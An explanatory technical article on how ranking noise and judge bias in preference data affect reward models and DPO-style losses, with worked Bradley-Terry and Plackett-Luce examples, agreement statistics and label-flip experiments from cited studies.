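# Noisy rankings and rewards in preference optimisation

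## Ranked responses and the losses that learn from them

In preference optimisation, developers train a language model on judgements about which responses are better than others. This stage comes after the model has learned to write fluent text and follow instructions. A judge reads a prompt (a question or request) and several responses, then ranks the responses from best to worst. Training on this preference ranking raises the probability of higher-ranked responses relative to lower-ranked ones.

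The judge may be a person, a second language model, or a reward model, which is trained to score each response by how much people would prefer it. All of these get some orders wrong. People and language models also change their answers when asked the same question twice. Ranking noise is any difference between the recorded order and the order the developers meant to teach. Its effect on the finished model depends on how the ranking was produced and on the formula for the loss, the quantity that training minimises.

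### How a list gets its order

In an early OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text. Showing four at once meant that a person had to read and understand the prompt only once to compare them all. The team had also tried asking for numerical scores, but people could not make fine distinctions consistently. In synthetic tests, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

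A full ranking yields more comparisons than a single pick. A list of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36. If reading a prompt takes as long as reading a response, ranking four responses requires five readings, while six separate comparisons, each with its own prompt, require eighteen.

OpenAI used this saving on a larger scale for InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced. To speed up collection, OpenAI's contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Comparisons from one prompt are strongly correlated, and when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfit after a single pass, meaning it learned the training examples too closely to do well on new ones. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt together in one training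 step. Errors can be correlated too, because a judge who misreads one of four responses can get up to three of the six pairs wrong.

Models can also rank the responses. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, sampled eight responses per prompt from their starting model and compared every pair with an 11-billion-parameter ranking model. Each response's label was its average probability of winning, and these labels set the order. Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, started with human-judged pairs, added responses from other language models, and used a reward model to re-rank the longer lists because ranking them by hand would have taken too much time and money.

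Machine judgement has since become the usual source of rankings. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes most of the popular datasets for training directly on preferences as synthetic, with a leading model rating the outputs of others. Two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs in which the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model of the same family. Presumably the small model sometimes writes the better answer, so some pairs are ranked wrongly even though nobody misjudged them.

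### From scores to orders

To learn from a ranking, one needs a model of how rankings arise from quality. The Bradley-Terry model covers two responses. Each response has a score r, and the chance that one beats the other depends only on the difference of their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Four responses to one prompt, A, B, C and D, might have scores of 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. Each response beats the next one down, 0.5 below it, about 62% of the time. With a gap of 1.0, the higher-scoring response wins about 73% of the time. A beats D, at a gap of 1.5, about 82% of the time, so a judge who follows the model exactly still prefers the worst response to the best in almost one comparison out of five. Adding ten to all four scores would not change these probabilities.

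The Plackett-Luce model extends the idea to whole rankings. It picks the best response from the full list, then the best of the rest, and so on until nothing is left to choose. Writing r₍ᵢ₎ for the score of the response in place i, the chance of a given order is

$$P(\text{order}) = \prod_{i=1}^{K}\frac{e^{r_{(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

The last factor is always 1, so a list of K responses involves K−1 real choices. For the order A, B, C, D there are three:

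| Responses left | Pick | Chance of that pick | Minus its logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | A | 4.48 / 9.85 = 46% | 0.79 |
| B, C, D | B | 2.72 / 5.37 = 51% | 0.68 |
| C, D | C | 1.65 / 2.65 = 62% | 0.47 |
| Whole order | | 14% | 1.94 |

So the order that matches the scores comes up only about 14% of the time, though it is still the most likely of the 24 possible orders. The exact reverse has a chance below 1%. The two models are consistent with each other, so A ranks somewhere above D in 82% of rankings drawn from Plackett-Luce, just as in a direct comparison. The loss that Ziegler and colleagues used for their pick of four corresponds to only the first row of the table.

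### The implicit score

Developers used to turn such preferences into a better model in two steps. They fitted a reward model to the comparisons, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's responses, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen earlier copy, the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the separate reward model is unnecessary. Their method, DPO, starts from the same goal. For a prompt x and responses y, find the model π that maximises

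$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and β sets the price of drifting from the reference model. Dividing by −β turns the problem into a minimisation, and some rearrangement shows that the quantity to minimise equals the divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π does not affect. A divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best model is therefore that distribution itself:

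$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In words, one takes the reference model, multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling is the awkward part. Z(x), the normalising constant, is a sum over every text that the model could possibly write, and estimating it is expensive. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

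$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

and the troublesome term depends on the prompt alone. Put the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π\*, and the other term becomes the implicit score:

$$g(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels, and the difference between the rewards equals the difference between the implicit scores. In the Plackett-Luce model, the constant multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by the same factor, which cancels at each stage. Both cancellations require the responses to share a prompt, because the constant differs between prompts.

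Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default. At that setting, an implicit score of 1.5 means that the trained model gives the whole response about three million times the probability it had under the reference model. For a response of 200 tokens (the word pieces in which a language model writes), each token is on average roughly 8% more probable.

### The pairwise loss and the Plackett-Luce loss

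Both losses are minus the logarithm of the probability that the model's current implicit scores give to the recorded preference. For a single pair, with the preferred response marked w and the rejected one l, this is

$$\ell_{\text{pair}} = -\log\sigma\big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)\big)$$

and for a ranking of K responses it is

$$\ell_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{e^{g_{(i)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g_{(j)}}}$$

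When K = 2, the sum has one term, the first response's share of the two exponentials. This share equals σ of the score difference, so the two losses are the same.

Training usually starts from a copy of the reference model, so every implicit score begins at zero. All 24 orders of four responses are then equally likely, and the Plackett-Luce loss on any of them is log 24, or 3.18. If training brings the scores of A, B, C and D to 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the loss on the order A, B, C, D falls to 1.94, as shown in the table.

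The Plackett-Luce loss is listwise, meaning that it works on the whole ranked list at once. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, point out that it gathers information from K−1 successive choices, more than any single pair from the list can supply. Song and colleagues reached almost the same formula by contrasting the best response with all the others, dropping it, and repeating, and they noticed the similarity to Plackett-Luce afterwards. They score each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model.

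In practice pairs still dominate, and Lambert describes the Plackett-Luce form of DPO as far less used. This form also learns only from the order of the responses, which is a weakness when rankings are noisy. Liu and colleagues give the example of two lists, one with quality labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 and the other with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. The loss treats them alike, although a swap in the second list would hardly matter. Some other listwise losses weight pairs by the size of the gap between their labels. Reinforcement learning on groups of responses ignores the order and uses how far each reward is above or below the group's average, which is called the group-relative advantage.

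### Three sources of noise

Ranking errors do little harm when judges behave as the Plackett-Luce model describes, because the loss already accounts for that kind of randomness. Most of their rankings will differ from the correct order A, B, C, D, but given enough rankings, the scores that make them most probable are still the right ones. Errors that follow some other pattern can make the scores wrong, and their effect depends on where they come from.

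One source of noise is error in recording a stable preference. The judge thinks A is better than B, but the file ranks B above A because somebody lost concentration or misunderstood the guidelines. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which is based on a literature review and interviews, reserves the word "error" for cases in which annotators did not follow their instructions, and it recommends retraining them, giving them feedback or filtering them out. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) also lists mistakes by the people who run the study. A form that requires a strict order will also record a false preference whenever the judge sees a tie.

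A judge may instead have no stable answer to record. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023), a study of disagreement over legal cases, cites an earlier taxonomy that lists changes in a person's mental state over time among the sources of disagreement. The problem is worse when outputs are similar. Ziegler and colleagues found that such pairs often have no clear right answer, and that people who understood the task in the same way and tried to be consistent still disagreed. A language model acting as judge varies because it chooses its words partly at random. Lambert mentions the usual practice of setting the sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, to zero.

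Sometimes annotators disagree because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 cases of disagreement from each of two preference datasets. Often the prompt was vague, and each response answered a reasonable reading of it. Other disagreements were about layout, personal taste, or which of two refusals was better. Only some came from annotators missing mistakes in a response. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* calls disagreement rooted in personal beliefs and experience "signal" and reserves "noise" for the rest. The distinction is sensible, but a single recorded ranking does not show which of the two it contains, and the training loss treats both the same way.

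If half the judges hold the scores above and the other half hold the reverse, their pooled comparisons split evenly on every pair. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to that data are all equal, which matches neither group's preferences. More careful labelling would not help, because nobody made a mistake. Yet annotation managers often treat such disagreement as error. *Data Annotation as Measurement* reports research in which managers responded to widespread low agreement by rejecting annotators' work and refusing to pay for it, when the likelier explanation was that the items were ambiguous or impossible to judge.

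A single ranking in a dataset, such as B, A, C, D, could have come from any of these sources. Asking the same person again shows whether their ranking is stable, and asking several people shows whether they agree. Most datasets have too few repeated judgements for either check.

### Bias and variance

Some label error is variance, which scatters in all directions and averages out as labels accumulate. The rest is bias, which favours one direction and remains however many labels one collects. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) similarly distinguishes random from systematic variation, and notes that this difference determines whether a model can learn the pattern. Bias is therefore a problem for preference training, since a model that can learn a systematic error will reproduce it.

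Suppose a judge likes long answers and scores D 1.0 higher because it is long. A then beats D only 62% of the time instead of 82%, and D beats C more often than not. A thousand more labels from this judge would make the estimate of D's score more precise without removing the bias. A similar bias may have affected the work of Ziegler and colleagues, who trained a summarising model on 60,000 human comparisons. The model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, and they suspected that some labelers had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

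Machine judges are biased too. Lambert notes that they prefer longer outputs and outputs like their own. Setting the temperature to zero makes a judge's verdicts repeatable without removing either bias, which can make a biased judge look reliable.

Labelling errors distort the recorded preferences even when they don't systematically favour either response. If one label in ten flips at random, A's recorded win rate over D drops from 82% to about 75%. A still ranks above D, but the gap between them looks smaller than it is.

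### Measuring how far two rankings agree

Kendall's tau puts a number on the distance between a recorded ranking and the intended one. Go through all the pairs, count those that the two rankings put in the same order, subtract those that they put in opposite orders, and divide by the total:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exact reversals. Four responses make six pairs. Compared with the reference ranking A, B, C, D, the ranking B, A, C, D has five pairs right and one wrong, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

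Tau does not depend on where in the list the errors occur. A, B, D, C also scores 0.67, although it swaps only the two worst responses. The rankings D, A, B, C and A, D, C, B both have three pairs wrong and a tau of zero, but the first puts the worst response at the top and the second puts the best one there.

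## How noisy preference rankings are and what the noise costs

Researchers can't look up the correct order of four summaries, so they estimate ranking noise by measuring how often two judges agree on the same question, or by checking labels against those of a judge they trust more. Reported agreement ranges from 38% to above 90%, partly because the studies used different judges and questions.

### How often judges agree

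Ziegler and colleagues measured how often two people picked the same best response out of four, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, both on continuations meant to sound positive and on summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with their hired labelers only 38% of the time on the continuations and 46% on the summaries.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), by another OpenAI team, returned to the Reddit summaries but had labelers compare them in pairs instead of fours. The team trained its labelers closely, answered questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest performers. Labelers agreed with each other on 72% of comparisons, up from 60%, but random picks agree 50% of the time with pairs and only 25% with fours. The two figures can be put on one scale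 by subtracting chance agreement and dividing by the maximum possible gain over chance. Ziegler and colleagues then score (0.60 − 0.25)/0.75, or 0.47, and Stiennon's labelers score (0.72 − 0.50)/0.50, or 0.44.

The main improvement was in how well labelers agreed with researchers. On the same scale, agreement between Ziegler's labelers and the researchers was 0.17 and 0.28. Stiennon's labelers agreed with researchers on 77% of one set of comparisons, which is 0.54, while the researchers agreed with each other on only 73% of that set. These figures leave out comparisons on which either person was indifferent, so they probably overstate agreement slightly.

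Agreement also depended on where the two summaries came from. Researchers agreed about 80% of the time when comparing a machine summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained model. Developers who sample a list of responses from one model are collecting the harder kind of comparison.

Responses to general instructions seem harder to judge than summaries. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) tested 34 crowdworkers on 25 questions and kept the best 16. One worker's choice matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time, even though a majority should be easier to match than a single person.

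Agreement is higher in some newer datasets. In *TaP* (2025), which describes a way of generating preference data automatically, agreement between people approached 80%. People agreed with language models at about the same rate, and at 90% in the best case. Language models agreed with one another more than 90% of the time.

The way of asking matters too. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings, with five experts and fifty paintings in each of three categories. Every expert rated the paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs, and the team turned each expert's comparisons into a ranking. To measure agreement they used Kendall's W. For m judges who rank K items, add up the ranks that each item received and let S be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their average. Then

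$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(K^3-K)}$$

Kendall's W, which measures agreement among judges, is 1 when all their rankings are identical. If three judges rank four responses as ABCD, BACD and ABDC, the rank totals for A, B, C and D are 4, 5, 10 and 11. The squared deviations of these totals from their mean add up to S = 37, which gives a W of 0.82. With five judges, random rankings give a W of 0.2 on average.

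The experts' W averaged 0.795 for pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Comparisons had the higher W in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality judged (brushwork, composition and so on). Although each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons and got only one rating per expert for each quality, the advantage persisted when Zhao and colleagues equalised the number of judgements. Paintings are not model responses, but the result fits what Ziegler's team had found when they asked people for numerical scores.

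### Agreement is not accuracy

Suppose two judges each pick the better response with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

If two judges err independently and are equally likely to be wrong on every pair, 72% agreement means that each is right 83% of the time, so the noise rate is 17%. But if both always get the same 44% of pairs right and guess at random on the rest, they also agree on 72% of pairs, and the noise rate is 28%. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't determine the noise rate.

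Taking the most common of several labels for each pair can reduce noise. If all pairs were equally hard, the most common of three labels would agree with a researcher as accurate as a single labeler about 78% of the time. If all the errors came from pairs where labelers guessed at random, agreement would stay at 72%. Stiennon and colleagues saw a rise from 72% to 77%, so much of their labelers' noise apparently averaged out.

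Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, compared four sets of judgements on the Reddit summaries: the dataset's own labels, new human judgements, and those of two language models. Agreement ranged from 57% to 76%, and they inferred that roughly 25% to 45% of labels were noisy. This inference treats nearly every disagreement as an error in the label, as if the other judge were always right. If both judges were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, the same agreement figures would imply noise rates of about 14% to 31%.

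Other estimates measure how often labels disagree with a trusted reference. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects published noise rates of 19–37% for crowdworkers, 21–37% for reward models and 15% to about 41% for language models acting as judges. The references also contain errors, which account for some of the measured noise.

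Judges can agree because they make the same mistakes, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are right. Dubois and colleagues found that one GPT-4 annotator departed from its own majority answer on about 10% of pairs, compared with 35% for people. Yet the majority of four answers from one of their best GPT-4 annotators still differed from the human majority on a third of pairs. The agreement above 90% between language models in *TaP* could likewise come from shared habits. Agreement with people is better evidence there, but people also share habits. In the AlpacaFarm data, they chose the longer response 62% of the time and responses with lists 69% of the time.

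### Where disagreement comes from

Near-ties are the most obvious cause. In the worked example, two judges who exactly follow the Bradley-Terry model agree on A against D about 70% of the time, but on A against B only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Some pairs in the AlpacaFarm data differed only in punctuation. Annotators marked one response as "slightly better" in about 18% of pairs, but the training treated these labels like any others.

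Fatigue can cause errors even on easy comparisons. A tired judge who answers one question in ten at random will get 5% of answers wrong, however large the difference in quality. Judges may also gradually change their standards over thousands of examples. To check for this, Stiennon's team included comparisons between a basic model's summary and a human-written one in most batches, and found that the labelers' preference stayed about the same. This check would miss a labeler who gets careless in the last hour of every shift, because the lapses would recur in every batch.

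The order in which responses appear can raise or lower agreement without changing how well anyone judges. Suppose two judges choose the first response they see on the hardest fifth of pairs. They agree on all of those pairs if both see the same order, but on only about half if the order is randomised separately for each judge. Dubois and colleagues used simulated annotators that often preferred the first response. They randomised the order, which turns that consistent bias into scattered errors.

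Even when annotators are alert and the responses are clearly different, their tastes still differ. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) warns that merging annotators' labels hides these disagreements, so training rewards a decisive choice equally whether or not people agreed. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) extends the argument to experts and treats their disagreement as something to study, not only as a data-cleaning problem. It is hard to say how much of the noise in current models' data is really differences in taste. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

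When the researchers in Stiennon's project discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%, so differences in taste were probably not the main cause of disagreement. Some of the rise may be politeness, but people with firmly opposed preferences would not usually converge so easily.

### What wrong labels cost

Researchers measure the harm from noise by flipping labels on purpose and training on the result. Gao's team and Liang's team both did this with DPO, on Reddit summaries and dialogues from Anthropic, and counted how often the trained model beat the model it started from. Their set-ups differed in most other ways.

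| | Gao and colleagues | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | Sampled from the starting model | Taken from existing datasets |
| Labels before flipping | From an 11-billion-parameter reward model | From people |
| Trained model | T5-Large, 770 million parameters | GPT-J, 6 billion (summaries); Pythia, 2.8 billion (dialogue) |
| Judge of the result | The same reward model | Qwen-Max, a language model |
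| Results given | Averages of 5–10 runs | One win rate per setting |

In Gao's experiments, adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 0.3, but could lower it by 20 to 30 points when the rate was above 0.4. Training still helped when 45% of labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

Simple arithmetic explains part of this steepening. At the start of training every implicit score is zero, so a correct label and its flipped version push the model equally hard in opposite directions. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the average push is (1 − ε) − ε = 1 − 2ε of its full strength. Going from no noise to 10% removes a fifth of the full push, which a model with plenty of data can do without. Going from 40% to 50% removes the same amount, which is all that remains at 40%.

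Gao's team tried three kinds of noise: flipping labels at random, making errors more likely when two rewards were close, and adding a random error to each reward before comparing them. At the same noise rate, all three did similar damage. This is surprising because the last two methods put most of the errors on near-ties, where a mistake ought to matter less. One possible reason is that win rates give narrow and wide wins equal weight. Stronger regularisation, through a heavier penalty for leaving the reference model or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), did not generally reduce the damage and sometimes added to it.

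Liang's team reported a much sharper fall on the Reddit summaries. The DPO model's win rate dropped from 73.2% to 58.6% when they flipped 10% of the labels. It stayed there with 20% flipped, then fell to 50.7% at 30% and 46.7% at 40%. There was no similar fall on the dialogue data, where the win rate was 58.3% without flips, 62.5% with 10% and 59.2% with 40%. The team suggests that their starting model for dialogue had little left to gain because it had already trained on the preferred responses.

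Some of the difference between the two studies comes from what each counts as zero noise. In Gao's experiments the original labels are correct by definition, because the reward model that made them also judges the result. Liang's team flipped human labels, some of which were already wrong. If a share n is wrong and the experimenter flips a random share a, the new noise rate is

$$n + a(1-2n)$$

because flipping a wrong label corrects it. If a quarter of the human labels were wrong to begin with, flipping 10% would bring the noise rate to 30%, and flipping 40% would bring it to 45%. Liang's experiment would then have started close to where Gao's curve begins to steepen.

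Even so, a loss of almost 15 points from a rise of about 5 points in actual noise is hard to believe as a general rule. In the same table, one competing method, a variant of a different pairwise loss, improved from 52.9% to 71.9% when 10% of the labels were flipped. Noise would not normally produce a 19-point gain, so differences between individual training runs may account for much of the variation in the table. Gao's curves are a better guide to the shape of the decline, though they come from a small model tested on the reward that supplied its labels.

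### Noise and over-optimisation

The damage from training a reward model on noisy labels may appear only when developers optimise hard against that model. Dubois's team flipped 0%, 17.5%, 25% or 35% of the labels from their simulated annotators and trained a reward model on each version. They then sampled n responses to each prompt from an unchanged language model and kept the one with the highest reward. A larger n produces more candidates, including more bad responses that the reward model scores too highly.

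A larger n improved the results at first, but when 25% or more of the labels were flipped, the win rate fell as n kept growing, an effect called over-optimisation. The team chose 25% noise for their simulator because it was the lowest tested rate that caused this. In a related test, label flips mattered more than variety among annotators. Without flips, neither a single GPT-4 annotator nor a pool of 13 different simulated annotators produced the decline.

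The team also used reinforcement learning to train language models on these simulated preferences, and asked people to compare their answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The model trained on the pool with 25% flips won 43% of the time, no better than the 44% for the model it started from. A model trained on one consistent GPT-4 annotator won 50%. The pool also included weaker models and two annotators instructed to prefer long or short answers, so the flips are not the only difference between the two.

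### When a model can learn through the noise

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses the question mathematically. It measures the share of new pairs on which the trained model gives the worse response an implicit score equal to or higher than the better one's. In its simplified setting, each prompt has one of two single-token answers as its preferred response, and the model's internal representations of the prompts form two clusters, one for each answer. The clusters can vary in how far apart they are and in how tight they are, and a number γ measures the tightness.

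Their theorem covers DPO and several related losses, and applies to training that stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are far enough apart and there are N training pairs, then with high probability the error stays below

$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right) \quad\text{for noise rates up to}\quad \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

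Here c is a constant and d is the number of dimensions in the representation, which is 4,096 in some Llama models. The noise rate does not appear in the error bound, but it must stay under a limit that approaches one half as N grows. So with well-separated clusters and enough data, a model can learn almost perfectly from labels that are often wrong.

When the clusters are loose or close together, the amount of data needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, the factor 1/(1 − 2ε)² multiplies this bound by 4 at a noise rate of 25%, by 25 at 40% and by 100 at 45%. The factor is squared because random scatter falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the signal described earlier, 1 − 2ε, quadruples the data needed.

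Close to 50% noise, the expected error rises towards one half in a nearly straight line. A model trained with 60% of the labels flipped learns the opposite preferences from one trained with 40% flipped, and learns them equally well, so their expected errors add up to one. The same is true of any two noise rates equally far from 50%, so the error curve has no bend at that point.

Im and Li tested the theory by training Llama models on statements that express or reject a particular attitude. Accuracy held up under more noise for an attitude that the model represented as two well-separated clusters than for one whose clusters lay closer together. The instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter model separated the statements best and tolerated noise best, while a 3-billion-parameter model did worst on both. Im and Li suggest that developers could measure this separation before training to see whether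 ordinary DPO is likely to work despite the noise.

This kind of accuracy can overstate the quality of a model's text, because it depends only on which response scores higher. Random flips shrink the fitted gap between A and D from 1.5 to 1.12 at 10% noise, 0.52 at 30% and 0.26 at 40%, but accuracy on this pair stays perfect. A model trained towards the smaller gap shifts less probability from D to A, so its win rate can fall long before the order reverses.

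All of these measurements of the harm from noise, and Im and Li's theorem, concern only pairs. Gao's team sampled eight responses per prompt but split them into four separate pairs, so a misjudged response could spoil only one comparison, whereas in a ranked list it can spoil several. The error rate for pairs also differs from the error rate for whole rankings. If judges rank A, B, C and D according to the Plackett-Luce model, they get about 31% of the pairs wrong, but 86% of their rankings differ from the correct order.

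## How a wrong ranking changes what a listwise loss teaches

The Plackett-Luce loss treats a ranking as a series of choices among the responses not yet ranked. Each response takes part in every choice until it is picked, so misjudging it can affect several choices. The gradient of the loss measures this effect by giving the direction and strength with which one ranking pushes each response's implicit score.

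### The push on each response

Taking logarithms splits each stage of the loss into two parts:

$$\ell_{\text{PL}}=\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left(\log\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g_{(j)}}-g_{(i)}\right)$$

The last stage, with one response left, adds nothing to the loss. The score of the response in place m appears with a minus sign at the stage that picks it. It also appears inside the logarithm at that stage and at every earlier one. Differentiating such a logarithm gives the response's softmax share, which is its exponential divided by the sum over all responses still available. The gradient is therefore minus one, plus the response's share at every stage where it is still available:

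$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{PL}}}{\partial g_{(m)}}=-1+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{e^{g_{(m)}}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K}e^{g_{(j)}}}$$

Training moves each response's score in the opposite direction to its gradient, so a negative gradient raises the score. The gradients within a list always add up to zero, so when one score rises, at least one other falls.

Suppose the model's current scores for A, B, C and D are 1.5, 1.0, 0.5 and 0. If the recorded order is A, B, C, D, then D's shares at the four stages are 0.10, 0.19, 0.38 and 1, and its gradient is +0.67. The same calculation for some wrong orders gives:

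| Recorded order | Loss | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D (correct) | 1.94 | −0.54 | −0.22 | +0.10 | +0.67 |
| B, A, C, D | 2.23 | +0.08 | −0.72 | +0.02 | +0.62 |
| A, B, D, C | 2.44 | −0.54 | −0.22 | +1.10 | −0.33 |
| D, A, B, C | 3.44 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.73 | −0.90 |
| B, C, D, A | 4.45 | +1.90 | −0.72 | −0.60 | −0.58 |

Swapping C and D is a near-tie error because the two responses are almost equal in quality. The swap changes D's gradient from +0.67 to −0.33, so the loss now raises D when it should lower it. C's gradient moves by the same amount in the other direction. The gradients of A and B don't change, because C and D are both still available at the steps that place A and B.

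Recording D as the best response is a top-rank error, and it affects the whole list. D's gradient falls to −0.90. The gradient of A, the actual best response, goes from −0.54 to −0.04, so training on this list now barely teaches the model that A is good. B's small upward push becomes a small downward push, and C's downward push becomes about seven times as strong.

A ranking with D on top does no harm if it occurs only as often as the model predicts. When the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model with these scores, D comes first in 10% of them, and the gradients average to zero. If mistakes turn a random tenth of the lists into D, A, B, C, the average gradient on D becomes −0.09, and training raises its score above the correct value.

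### Why a misplaced response does so much damage

Errors at earlier stages affect more responses. A wrong pick at the first stage raises one response against all K−1 others, while a wrong pick at the last choice raises it against only one. In the example, the gradient is also larger at the first stage, where D's share is 10% and picking it gives −0.90, compared with a share of 38% and a gradient of −0.62 at the last choice. Once D has been picked, no later stage can lower its score.

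Moving a response from one end of a list of K responses to the other reverses its order relative to all K−1 others. With nine responses, a single misreading can therefore reverse eight pairs, while a near-tie error that swaps two neighbours reverses only one.

How far a response moves matters as well as the stage at which the mistake occurs. Swapping A and B gives a loss of 2.23, less than the 2.44 from swapping C and D, although the score gap is the same and the mistake comes earlier. The ranking passes over A at the first stage but picks it at the next, which offsets much of the added loss.

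Recording the best response as the worst, as a judge might because of a formatting fault, does even more damage than recording the worst as the best. In the order B, C, D, A, the loss lowers A's score at three stages in a row, and A's gradient reaches +1.90. The asymmetry is present from the start of training, when all implicit scores are zero. The four places in a list then have gradients of −0.75, −0.42, +0.08 and +1.08, so the loss pushes the last response hardest.

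The size of the loss doesn't show which response a wrong ranking affects most. The orders A, D, C, B and D, A, B, C both have three pairs wrong and a loss of 3.44, but A, D, C, B leaves A's gradient at −0.54 and mostly distorts B's.

### Pairs that share a response

Splitting a ranking into pairs does not make its errors independent. Nine responses form 36 pairs, but eight score differences are enough to determine the other 28.

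With InstructGPT's pairs shuffled into one dataset, each response could appear in K−1 separate training steps. A misread response pushed the reward model in the same wrong direction each time, as if several judges had confirmed the error. OpenAI's remedy of keeping a prompt's pairs in one batch amounts to averaging their losses:

$$\ell=-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{w\text{ above }l}\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

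The reward model now scores each response once, and training takes one step on the whole ranking. This also saves computing time, because nine responses need nine passes through the model, while scoring their 36 pairs separately needs 72. The average gives each prompt the same weight, so a nine-response ranking no longer counts six times as much as a four-response one.

The wrongly ordered pairs still count in the average. In a list of K responses, one misplaced response can reverse K−1 of the K(K−1)/2 pairs, or 2/K of them. That is half the pairs in a list of four and 22% in a list of nine. A single mistake therefore affects a smaller share of the pairs in a longer list, but longer lists are also harder to rank.

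### Whole rankings or separate pairs

Statistical theory gives a reason to prefer the full Plackett-Luce likelihood to splitting each ranking into pairs. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) compares the two ways of fitting a reward model. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features of the prompt and response, and that the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. With enough coverage, the errors in both methods' estimates of the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of rankings.

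The full likelihood is asymptotically more efficient than the split-pair method, meaning that with enough data its estimates vary less around the truth. The proof relies on the classical result that no well-behaved estimator does better than maximum likelihood in large samples when the model is correct. The split-pair method multiplies the pair probabilities as if the pairs were independent, which they aren't. Zhu and colleagues tested this prediction on simulated data with 10 to 500 rankings. The full likelihood had the smaller error as the samples grew, and its advantage was larger with nine responses per list than with four.

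When the responses are equally good and each has a separate score, n rankings of four responses give an estimated score difference with a variance of about 3.33/n for split pairs and 3.13/n for the full likelihood. With nine responses, the variances are about 2.96/n and 2.59/n. Splitting into pairs therefore takes about 6% more rankings to reach the same precision with lists of four, and 14% more with lists of nine.

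The efficiency result assumes that the model of human choice is correct. If it is wrong, each method still converges to a set of scores, but the two sets can differ, and more data does not remove the difference. Zhu and colleagues leave other models of human choice as an open question.

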